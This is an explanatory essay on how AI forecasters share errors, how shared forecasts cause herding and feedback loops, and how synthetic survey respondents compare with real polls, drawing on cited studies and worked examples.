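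These comparisons measure how much copies of one model agree with each other. They do not show that tuning makes one company's model more like another's, which matters more to a reader comparing AI forecasts from several firms. The agents also made no forecasts. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the questions had known answers that people often get wrong, which probably raised the correlation. An AI forecaster that runs its own searches may find different articles each time, a source of variety these agents lacked.

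*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models from different companies. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers didn't count as shared error. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random.

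Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. This suggests that leading models may become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. But accurate models miss only the hardest questions, and some of those probably have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, which would lead any good test-taker to the same error.

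### Shared mistakes and shared luck in real forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how strongly the errors (forecast minus outcome) of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without web search. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro treats the three models as equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models. The formula gives about 1.2 for three.

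Some of this correlation comes from luck in the outcomes. If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecaster's error is (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *o*), and the second part is the same for everyone. If two perfect forecasters give 70% to the same hundred events, their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Agreement among accurate forecasters is therefore not a flaw, and measured ρ will tend to rise as forecasters improve.

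Luck cannot explain all of the correlation between the models' errors. On the remaining 414 questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.100, and luck should have contributed no more than that. The three models averaged 0.234, so luck made up at most about 43% of their squared error. If the rest of their errors had been independent, the correlation would have been no higher than roughly 0.43. The models must also have shared mistakes of judgment or gaps in their news. All three also overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

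People share mistakes too, as *Newsweek*'s writers did in 1948 and pollsters did in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds, but the figure comes from earlier research that may not have counted luck the same way. The models may have learned some of their mistakes from people. Across five topics, the Metaculus crowd's biases before ChatGPT's launch had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. On technology questions, the crowd was 25.0 points too high and the models 24.9. Five topics are too few to be sure of the pattern.

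A live test on share prices found still more agreement. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, the calls were unanimously "buy" 97% of the time in a calm market and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same average accuracy.

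Most of the correlation came from the models' near-constant optimism, because three models that say "buy" about the same stock must all be right or all be wrong. The correlation lowered the accuracy of their combined vote by only about five percentage points, because pooling even fully independent votes adds little accuracy when each voter is right about 60% of the time.

### One algorithm for everybody

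Sharing a forecaster can make decisions worse even when that forecaster is better than the ones people used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a version of this for hiring. In its model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

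Their theorem covers any level of human accuracy. It shows that there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever its rival does, although the two hires together would be better if both firms ranked candidates themselves. It requires two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice.
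- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often get its first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan find the accuracy at which this benefit of ranking independently equals the algorithm's advantage, so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains nothing by using it too. If the rival also uses its own, less accurate ranking, it leaves better candidates for the other firm, and the two firms together do better than if both had used the algorithm. This is still true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, but not if it is nearly perfect.

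Kim and colleagues simulated a related problem with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank its applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

The theorem does not apply directly to public odds, because probabilities are not scarce and two newspapers can print the same one. But the formula for N_eff gives a similar result for averages. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.57 independent forecasters, so their average has 28% of one person's error variance. Suppose an AI forecaster has half of one person's error variance. Each person who adopts its number becomes more accurate, but if all ten adopt it, the error variance of their average rises from 28% to 50%. If the AI's error variance were below 28%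 of one person's, the average would improve too.

Other researchers think the danger is smaller. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can perform as well as any collection of separate ones if it combines them internally. In its simulations, this kind of shared algorithm did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much hiring markets can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. These results suggest that one dominant AI forecaster need not make public odds less accurate if it pools models and sources that really differ, though the public would still depend on a single number that someone could corrupt.

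### Mixing models

The simplest remedy is to combine models from different families, but whether it works depends on the weights. Suppose the better of two forecasters has an error variance of 1 and the weaker one has 2. If their errors are independent, a simple average has a variance of 0.75, lower than either forecaster's alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a variance of 1.10, higher than the better forecaster's alone. Giving the weaker forecaster a weight of about 18% instead of half lowers the variance to 0.95. Once the correlation passes 0.71, the best weight on the weaker forecaster is negative.

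Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to draw five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. They work for Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters. The best team used one forecast each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 and two from a model the company had trained for forecasting. Rebuilding the team without Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other. The team was the best of 101 combinations on the same 113 questions, so luck probably exaggerates its advantage, and the paper reports no error margins.

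Peng and colleagues ran a harder test, using 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench. In each of 16 groups, they left out the best model and tested whether a pool of two weaker ones could match it. They learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model, but each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the most successful one was probably lucky. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best model with learned weights, and only 6% did with equal weights. Pools of three models succeeded in 12 groups, and pools of four or five succeeded in 11.

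Learned weights can be very different from the equal weights of a simple average. When Douven combined 15 models using a regression trained on earlier questions, nine of them got negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy. The regression's Brier score was 0.241, much better than the linear average's 0.313 but only just better than always saying 50%. Manifold's prices were still far more accurate. Even when Douven used the market price from the date each model's training data ended, the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's.

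Combining forecasts can also do worse than using the best forecaster alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and 20 language models assessed new ventures before the outcomes were known. Every combination, including those of people and models, did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combinations did not use learned weights, and adding much weaker forecasters to a strong one made its ranking less accurate.

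### Giving agents roles, evidence or stakes

A developer with only one model can prompt its copies to reason differently, though this gives them no new facts. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. This lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised N_eff from 1.57 to 2.05. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a change well within the margin of error. Varying the randomness of the copies' answers lowered the correlation almost as much, but accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with uniform copies. Mixing Llama with the Chinese model Qwen2.5 produced the lowest correlation, about 0.40.

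Agents that read different documents bring in different facts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows the benefit in an idealised model where each document has its own independent error. Suppose five agents can each read two of ten documents. If they all read the same two, their average has half the error variance of a single document, and if they divide up all ten, it has a tenth. One agent that could read all ten would do equally well, so dividing the reading helps only when there is too much for one agent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model.

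Pooling is harder when the models belong to rival firms, because each has a reason to exaggerate its confidence and gain influence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a betting scheme to deal with this. Each model submits a forecast and a wager *w*, and the wagers become the weights in the pooled forecast. After the outcome, a model receives

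payout = *w* × (its score − a baseline from the other models' scores − *cw*),

where *c* is a fixed charge on large wagers and a higher score is better. The baseline does not depend on the model's own forecast, so an honest forecast maximises its expected payout. If it expects to beat the baseline by *A*, its best wager is *A*/2*c*. A model that expects to win by twice as much therefore stakes twice as much, and one that expects to lose stakes nothing.

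On four question-answering tests and one forecasting test, the scheme was as accurate as methods in which a central organiser learns the weights. But it rewards a model for being more accurate than the others, so a weaker model with independent errors would stake nothing even when its forecast could improve the average.

Begin and colleagues propose that prediction markets monitor N_eff and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. Disclosure is easier than monitoring, and it would also let readers of a website that lists several AI forecasts at least see whether five matching numbers came from five models or one. Measuring N_eff takes many resolved questions, and an estimate that doesn't separate forecasters' errors from luck in how those questions resolved will make good forecasters look like copies of one another.

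## How a shared forecast can cause herding and feed back on itself

Forecasters can make the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers, as copies of one language model do. Publishing a forecast can also cause herding, in which people give their own evidence too little weight because of what others have said or done. They may defer to the forecast because it is probably right, or lean towards it because they want to agree with everyone else. The forecast can mislead its maker too, if the maker's sources have started to repeat it.

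### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how sensible people can end up ignoring their own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. Suppose four analysts, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, take turns predicting whether a party will win the Senate. Beforehand, yes and no are equally likely. Each analyst has a private clue, such as a talk with a campaign manager, that is right two times in three. They hear the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and an analyst who finds yes and no equally likely tosses a coin.

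Ann follows her clue and says yes. Ben also says yes if his clue agrees with hers. If it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he tosses the coin.

If Ann and Ben have both said yes, Carla can work out the odds from their answers. Ann's answer makes a win twice as likely as a loss. Ben's answer is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. He would say yes five times in six if the party were going to win and four times in six if it were going to lose, a ratio of 1.25. Together the two answers put the odds of a win at 2.5 to 1, a 71% chance. If Carla's own clue points to no, it halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, which is still a 56% chance. She therefore says yes whatever her clue. Dev can see this, so he learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same odds as she did and says yes too, as does everyone after him.

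This is an information cascade. With clues of this quality, a line of a thousand analysts settles on the right answer about 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% that one analyst achieves alone. A majority vote of 101 analysts who answered privately would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Following the others is reasonable for Carla because it improves her own chances, but it hurts the people after her, who never find out what she knew.

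Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. Suppose a thousand analysts have said yes, and then someone publishes a poll that points to no and is as reliable as one analyst's clue. The odds of yes drop to 1.25 to 1, and the next analyst again follows their own clue.

Cascades also depend on how much each person reveals. If the analysts gave probabilities, Ann would say 67%, and Ben would say 80% or 50% depending on his clue. Carla could then work out both clues and add her own. Published odds are therefore less likely to cause a cascade than predictions that only name a winner, which is all *Newsweek* asked of its fifty writers in 1948.

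An AI forecaster can start a cascade with the first person. If its yes-or-no call is right 75% of the time, an analyst with a contrary clue still puts the chance that the AI is right at 60% and goes along with it. Everyone else does the same. The herd is then right 75% of the time, up from 71% without the AI, but the analysts never reveal their clues, so the group does far worse than it could by pooling them.

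### The pull of a public number

People also rely on a public forecast when they gain by agreeing with others. A trader who plans to sell before the election cares what other traders will pay, and a pundit suffers less for a mistake that everyone made.

The economists Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled this. (Stephen Morris is not the Morris who runs FiftyPlusOne.) Each person estimates an unknown number, such as the winning margin, from a public forecast and a private piece of evidence. The precision of each is 1 divided by the variance of its error, written α for the public forecast and β for the private evidence. A share *r* of each person's reward depends on being close to other people's estimates, and the rest depends on being close to the truth. The weight that each person puts on the public forecast is then

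α / (α + β(1 − *r*)).

If the two sources are equally precise, someone who cares only about the truth gives the public forecast a weight of 50%. The weight rises to 67% when *r* is 1/2 and to 80% when *r* is 3/4. The public forecast is the better guide to what other people will say, because they have all seen it. But any error in it then enters everyone's estimate. The average squared error is

[α + β(1 − *r*)²] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]².

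The table applies this formula with the private precision β set to 1.

| Precision of the public forecast | Error if nobody cares about matching | Weight on the forecast when *r* = 3/4 | Error when *r* = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.89 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 94% | 0.22 |

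When people care a lot about matching each other, they rely on a public forecast more than its quality justifies. As a result, raising a poor forecast's precision from 0.05 to 0.125 increases the average error from 1.25 to 1.33.

Many readers took this as an argument against publishing information, especially by central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment on *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the harm is rare. Making a public forecast more precise increases the error only if people care more about matching one another than about the truth (*r* above 1/2) and the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private evidence. A public forecast that is at least as precise as private evidence is always better than none. In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted his conclusions but added that when *r* is close to 1, a forecast has to be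 nearly as precise as private evidence to be better than none.

An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters is surely more than an eighth as precise as a typical reader's own knowledge of a Senate race, so in this model, publishing its forecast brings individual readers closer to the truth.

Their reply also considers a public forecast that shares its errors with private opinion, which is closer to the case of an AI that reads the same polls and commentary as everyone else. In its example, a central bank can publish its best estimate, with an error variance of 0.5, or a cruder one that ignores a source tainted by conventional wisdom, with a variance of 1. If that source carries twice as much of the shared error as people's own information does, people end up closer to the truth after the cruder estimate, with an average squared error of 0.35 rather than 0.39. Svensson thinks it more sensible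 to assume that the source and people's own information carry the shared error equally. In that case, people end up closer to the truth after the best estimate, with an average squared error of 0.20 rather than 0.35.

A group's average is more vulnerable than its members to errors in a public forecast. Averaging partly cancels people's private errors but not the error in a forecast they all use, so Morris and Shin note that a person who cares about the average would want everyone to give the public forecast little weight. In the earlier example of ten people, the error variance of their average was 28% of one person's, and it rose to 50% when they all adopted an AI's number. If each of them instead combines the AI's forecast with their own evidence in proportion to precision, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the figure is 25%, slightly below the original 28%. If they care as much about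 matching one another as about being right, it rises to about a third. An organiser can avoid this loss of accuracy by collecting people's forecasts before showing them the AI's.

### Pollsters near Election Day

Pollsters have good reason to match one another. A firm looks incompetent if its last poll is wrong and far from the others, but its reputation suffers little if the other firms are wrong too. Pollsters can herd by adjusting their weighting until an odd result looks normal, or by not publishing it.

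Before the 2015 general election, the British polling firm Survation withheld its final poll, which put the Conservatives six points ahead of Labour while other firms' polls showed a near tie. The Conservatives won by more than six points. Survation's chief executive later said that he had "chickened out" of publishing the poll.

Herding can be detected because sampling error should make polls differ even when every firm reports its results honestly. In a tied race, the lead in a poll of 800 people has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only about half of such polls should show a lead of less than 2.5 points either way. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Nate Silver found that close to four in five swing-state polls showed a lead that small. This does not prove that firms copied one another, because many had weighted their samples by how respondents said they had voted in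 2020, which pulls polls towards the previous result and makes them more alike.

Herding of this kind can make each poll look more accurate while making the polling average worse, because the average loses the outlying results that would have corrected it. AI forecasts could give pollsters another number, updated daily, to stay close to.

### When an AI learns from people it has influenced

An AI forecaster that searches the web reads prices, polls and commentary, some of it written by people who have read its last forecast. Central banks have a similar problem when they look to markets for guidance. The more a bank has shaped what traders believe, the more it will "see merely its own reflection", as the 2006 reply puts it.

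Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, built a model of this feedback. Each person starts with one private piece of evidence about an unknown number. All the evidence is equally good, so the best possible estimate is the simple average. In each round, people and the AI then update as follows:

person's new belief = (1 − *c*) × average of neighbours' beliefs + *c* × AI's output

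AI's new output = (1 − *s*) × AI's old output + *s* × average of people's current beliefs.

Here *c* is how much a person relies on the AI, and *s* is how fast the AI refreshes. Both averages can count some people more than others, because people trust some neighbours more and the AI's training data may contain more from one group than another. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the model measures how far that belief is from the simple average.

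Suppose a population has a majority of 200 people and a minority of 100, and any two people are ten times as likely to talk to each other if they belong to the same group. Minority members then give about 17% of their attention to the majority, while majority members give only 5% of theirs to the minority. Without any AI, the majority's evidence has 78% of the influence on the consensus, although it makes up 67% of the total evidence.

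If we add an AI trained on both groups in proportion to their size, the paper's formula should give the majority 67% of the influence.

| Who relies on the AI | No AI | Slow AI (*s* = 0.1) | Fast AI (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally (*c* = 0.5) | 78% | 67% | 69% |
| Mostly the minority (0.9 against 0.1) | 78% | 74% | 83% |
| Mostly the majority (0.9 against 0.1) | 78% | 63% | 55% |

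The slow AI brings the consensus closer to the best estimate in every row. The fast AI does so when both groups rely on it equally, but otherwise leaves the consensus further from that estimate than having no AI. When mostly minority members use the AI, they soon replace their own beliefs with its output. Their evidence then remains mainly in what the AI learned at the start, which a fast AI quickly overwrites with the majority's views. A slow AI keeps more of what it learned before it had influenced anyone.

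Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They look for training mixes that improve on having no AI at every level of segregation within a range and for every pattern of reliance. A range of mixes does this if the AI's speed is below a threshold, but essentially none does above it. A faster AI may still help, but its designer cannot guarantee a benefit without knowing who talks to whom and who uses the system.

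The model also compares one global AI with several local ones. Each group has evidence on a different topic, as people in two states might each know about their own Senate race. A local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. These local AIs improve learning on both topics, compared with no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because weighting the training towards one group helps learning on that group's topic but harms it on the other.

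The result depends on the global AI using the same mix of sources for every topic. A language model with web search can consult different sources for different questions. A single service that chose its sources well for each topic would have much of the advantage of several local ones.

Other assumptions fit AI forecasters only partly. Groups do differ in how much they use AI, and systems that search the web refresh quickly. But people in the model receive no evidence after the first round, whereas a real campaign brings new polls every week. The model's AI also averages beliefs without learning whether they were true, whereas a developer who scores forecasts against outcomes can give less weight to sources that have been misleading. This correction works well for questions that resolve every few weeks, such as interest-rate decisions. It is weak for Senate control, which is decided every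 two years, and not yet possible for respiratory infections in 2040. The feedback that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is most plausible on questions that resolve this slowly.

### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a party would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody published odds, and that every ten points of published confidence above 50% lowers that chance by one point because some supporters stay at home. Publishing 80% would lower the true chance to 77%. Only a forecast of 77.3% would still be correct after people had read it.

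A forecast that helps the favourite win is harder to judge. In a crowded primary, donors might back only candidates with good published odds. The same candidate could then have an 80% chance of winning if the published forecast was 80%, and a 20% chance if it was 20%. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated and earn an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), so neither measure would show that the forecast had helped decide the result.

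*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that odds affect turnout. In its experiments, win probabilities made people more certain of the result and confused many of them. They also reduced voting in an economic game (Pew Research Center, *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*), though people may behave differently in a real election. Westwood and colleagues also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report voting, but this could be because people who care little about politics are more likely both to assume a clear winner and to stay at home.

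Field experiments give mixed results on whether people are more likely to vote when they expect a close race. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters in the 2010 elections for state governor different polls, only some of which suggested a close race. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, did find an effect in seven states. Telephone messages that described a type of contest as decided by few votes raised turnout more than either messages that described it as decided by many or standard reminders to vote. But a phone call about the value of a vote is a stronger prompt than a percentage on a website, so a published forecast may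 have a smaller effect.

Together these studies suggest that odds have at most a small effect on turnout, though even that could matter in a close race. If overconfident supporters stay home and a candidate's lead shrinks from 3 points to 2.5, with a margin of error of 5, the candidate's chance of winning falls from 88% to 84%.

Odds probably matter more in primaries. A commenter on *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that voters have more reason to look at the polls when they must choose among many similar candidates without party labels to guide them.

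### Do AI agents herd?

AI agents may read published odds more often than people do, so their tendency to herd matters. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment with AI agents in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Traders take turns trading an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

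The AI agents followed their own signal in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored it in a cascade in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and traded against the trend when they did. They relied on their signals too much, and sometimes lost money by disregarding what earlier trades revealed. The agents herded more when the researchers told them how to maximise profit, but still tended not to herd. This reliance on their own signals would be useful in a market, because a trader who acts on private evidence reveals it to everyone else.

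In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders also kept prices closer to an asset's underlying value than people do and produced no large bubbles.

Two other experiments found more herding. Hu and Zhao (*Fin-Bias*, 2026) gave 18 models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. When they removed the analyst's rating, GPT-5 still matched it 87.4% of the time, because the rest of the report already leaned that way. When they left the rating in, agreement rose to 94.6%. When they replaced it with a false rating that contradicted the report, even GPT-5 and GPT-4 sometimes followed the false one.

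The analysts rated 72% of companies bullish and 0.3% bearish. When the researchers graded the companies by later share prices, 30% were bullish and 30% bearish. Both the analysts and the models that saw their ratings were right about a third of the time. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports improved some models' accuracy by two to four percentage points.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Agents took turns recommending songs after reading the lyrics. Some saw how many recommendations each song already had, and some also saw the songs sorted by popularity. The researchers measured how much the results differed from those of agents who saw no counts.

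On average, the 13 models' choices shifted about nine times as far as people's had when they saw only the counts, and four times as far when popularity also set the order. In the sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for every model. In 15 of the 16 human groups, choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal over time, but the AI groups did not do so consistently. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the songs were sorted. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to the songs and the agents only read the words. There is also no correct choice of song, so an agent has less reason to resist the crowd than it would when forecasting.

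The results differ partly because the tasks do. In the Federal Reserve experiment, agents had a clear private signal and knew how reliable it was. The models that rated companies or songs had to form a judgment from a long text, with someone else's verdict beside it. An AI forecaster reading news about a Senate race faces the second kind of task, because many of the articles quote the odds. The Federal Reserve experiment also used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their behaviour may not carry over to current systems.

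Developers could measure the problem by borrowing Hu and Zhao's method and running an AI forecaster twice on the same question, changing only the odds quoted in the articles it reads. If a quoted price rises from 60% to 80% and the forecast rises by almost as much, the system is mostly copying. Some movement can be justified because a real price contains information, but the forecast should move less for a thinly traded market than for a busy one. A system whose forecasts moved equally in both cases would be herding.

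## What polls measure that a model cannot supply

Many of the figures that traders and AI forecasters rely on during a campaign are based on voters' answers to pollsters. Modellers and traders use those answers to estimate the odds of who will win, but the answers also show what people want. A reader with a good AI forecast may have little reason to look up the polls on a Senate race. But a senator cannot learn from a 76% chance of a Democratic Senate whether voters care more about rents or taxes. Some companies now offer AI-generated answers to that kind of question too.

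### Questions that no event settles

A question about Senate control resolves on a known date, and anyone can then score the forecasts. But if a poll finds that 58% of people want the government to limit rents, no later event will show whether that figure was right. Researchers can only compare it with other polls, preferably ones with better samples. They cannot grade such answers with Brier scores, and a developer cannot correct an AI system by checking its answers against outcomes.

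Elections also give limited information about what voters want. The 2026 result shows that enough states elected Democrats to change control of the Senate, but it doesn't show which policies their voters supported. Winners tend to claim support for their whole programme, and polls on particular issues are one of the few ways to check that claim.

Polls may be better at reporting opinion than at predicting elections. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) reports that surveys measure attitudes well and candidate preferences fairly accurately. Predicting who will vote is much harder, because people tend to describe themselves as the voters they would like to be. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that that year's polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

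Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at the Pew Research Center, argues in its *Q&A* on the future of polling that polls "give the public a voice" and let leaders know what hardships people face. On this view, even accurate simulated answers would be a poor substitute, because nobody in the public would have spoken. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* similarly argues that the legitimacy of policy decisions often depends on hearing the people most affected.

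Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about leaders asking an AI what the public thinks and then repeating the answer to the public (Karpas, 2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*). She fears people would then form their views around an artificial picture of themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the same feedback, but here the questions have no result to correct it.

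Real polls are partly artificial too, because pollsters weight the answers of the people they reach to represent those they don't, and a badly weighted poll can be far off. But respondents can still give answers that nobody expected. A language model is least likely to produce such answers when opinion has just changed, when a new poll is most useful.

### How a company makes a synthetic respondent

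Synthetic respondents are survey answers that a language model generates while playing a person with given traits. The survey company Verasight built a sample of them for the 2026 Senate elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. **Describe the population.** Verasight began with a table of 21 million cells, each a combination of traits such as age, education and past vote. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party.
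2. **Draw the personas.** From this table it drew 1,000 imaginary people, or "personas", for each state, so that common combinations of traits appeared more often.
3. **Ask the question.** It gave each persona's description to GPT-6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and recorded how likely the model thought that person was to vote for each candidate.
4. **Add up the answers.** It combined these probabilities into an estimate for the state.

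Real people therefore supply much of the information before the model answers any questions. Without election returns and Pew's interviews, Verasight would not have known how many Republicans to put in its Ohio sample.

Other researchers use more detailed personas. Argyle and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Verasight, based theirs on thousands of real respondents to a long-running academic election survey. A "digital twin" goes further and imitates one particular person, using an interview or that person's earlier answers. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) studied the 2026 House elections with personas that had biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The personas then answered questions on turnout and candidate choice in stages, as psychologists think survey respondents do.

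### What the tests found

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins against high-quality polls. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found them especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

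An example with invented numbers shows how both faults can arise together. Suppose 70% of older adults and 40% of younger adults favour a policy, and the two groups are the same size. True support is 55%, and the groups differ by 30 points. If a model gives every persona the most likely answer for its group, all the older personas will favour the policy and none of the younger ones will. The gap becomes 100 points, but overall support is 50%, close enough to the true figure that a buyer who checked only the total would miss the problem.

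Verasight recorded probabilities instead of single answers, which avoids this problem, but it found the opposite one. Its personas got the direction of most demographic divides right but understated their size. They did worst with young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are hard to predict from party loyalty.

Verasight tested its synthetic respondents on Senate races that had not yet been decided, to avoid the leaked answers that can spoil a backtest. The researchers fixed their estimates for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote, then compared them with the polling averages from the same day.

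| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin (root mean squared error) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical miss without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners named correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared typical miss equals the squared lean plus the variance around it. For the synthetic respondents, √(8.3² − 5.7²) is about 6.0. Both methods missed by a lot. Both also leaned, and that lean accounts for much of the difference between them. Fourteen races in one year are too few to say how large the polls' advantage usually is. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, co-wrote the study, so both have an interest in the polls winning. But the study used a recent model and reported the polls'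 errors as openly as those of the synthetic respondents.

Jonaitis and colleagues found an error in the other direction. Personas with only demographic traits were less favourable to Democrats than the polls were. Adding biographies, memories and news moved the estimate the right way but much too far, to a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the House vote, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Given Keeter's finding, the polls probably understated the Democratic lead somewhat, but they would have to be off by ten points to explain the whole gap.

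The two results show why synthetic samples are hard to correct. One method leaned Republican and another leaned Democratic in the same election year, so a company cannot correct every sample by subtracting a fixed error. Only real polls or votes revealed which way each method leaned.

### The case for synthetic samples

The most obvious argument for synthetic respondents is price. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute survey to 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine-learning researcher. A synthetic survey costs far less. If buyers can choose between a cheap estimate with an 8.3-point error and an expensive one with a 6.4-point error, many will take the cheap one. In a district where nobody would have paid for a poll, the synthetic estimate doesn't replace anything, but it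 needs to be more accurate than a projection from the last election's results, which costs even less.

A model's answers do sometimes match people's. The language model in Argyle and colleagues' study gave the same vote as the real respondent 90% of the time. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, an undated set of experiments by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports results within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and within 1.8 points on which party people would back for Congress.

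Polls of real people may be less consistent than their customers assume. Researchers at the London School of Economics and Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic audiences, gave the same survey to several online panels with the same quotas. Estimates of voting intention differed by 10 to 20 percentage points between panels, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. CMOtech UK, a trade publication, reports that the synthetic audience fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. The differences between panels are good evidence against trusting any single online panel. The study is weaker evidence for the synthetic audience, because a range as wide as 20 points is easy to fall within and one of the study's leaders works for Electric Twin.

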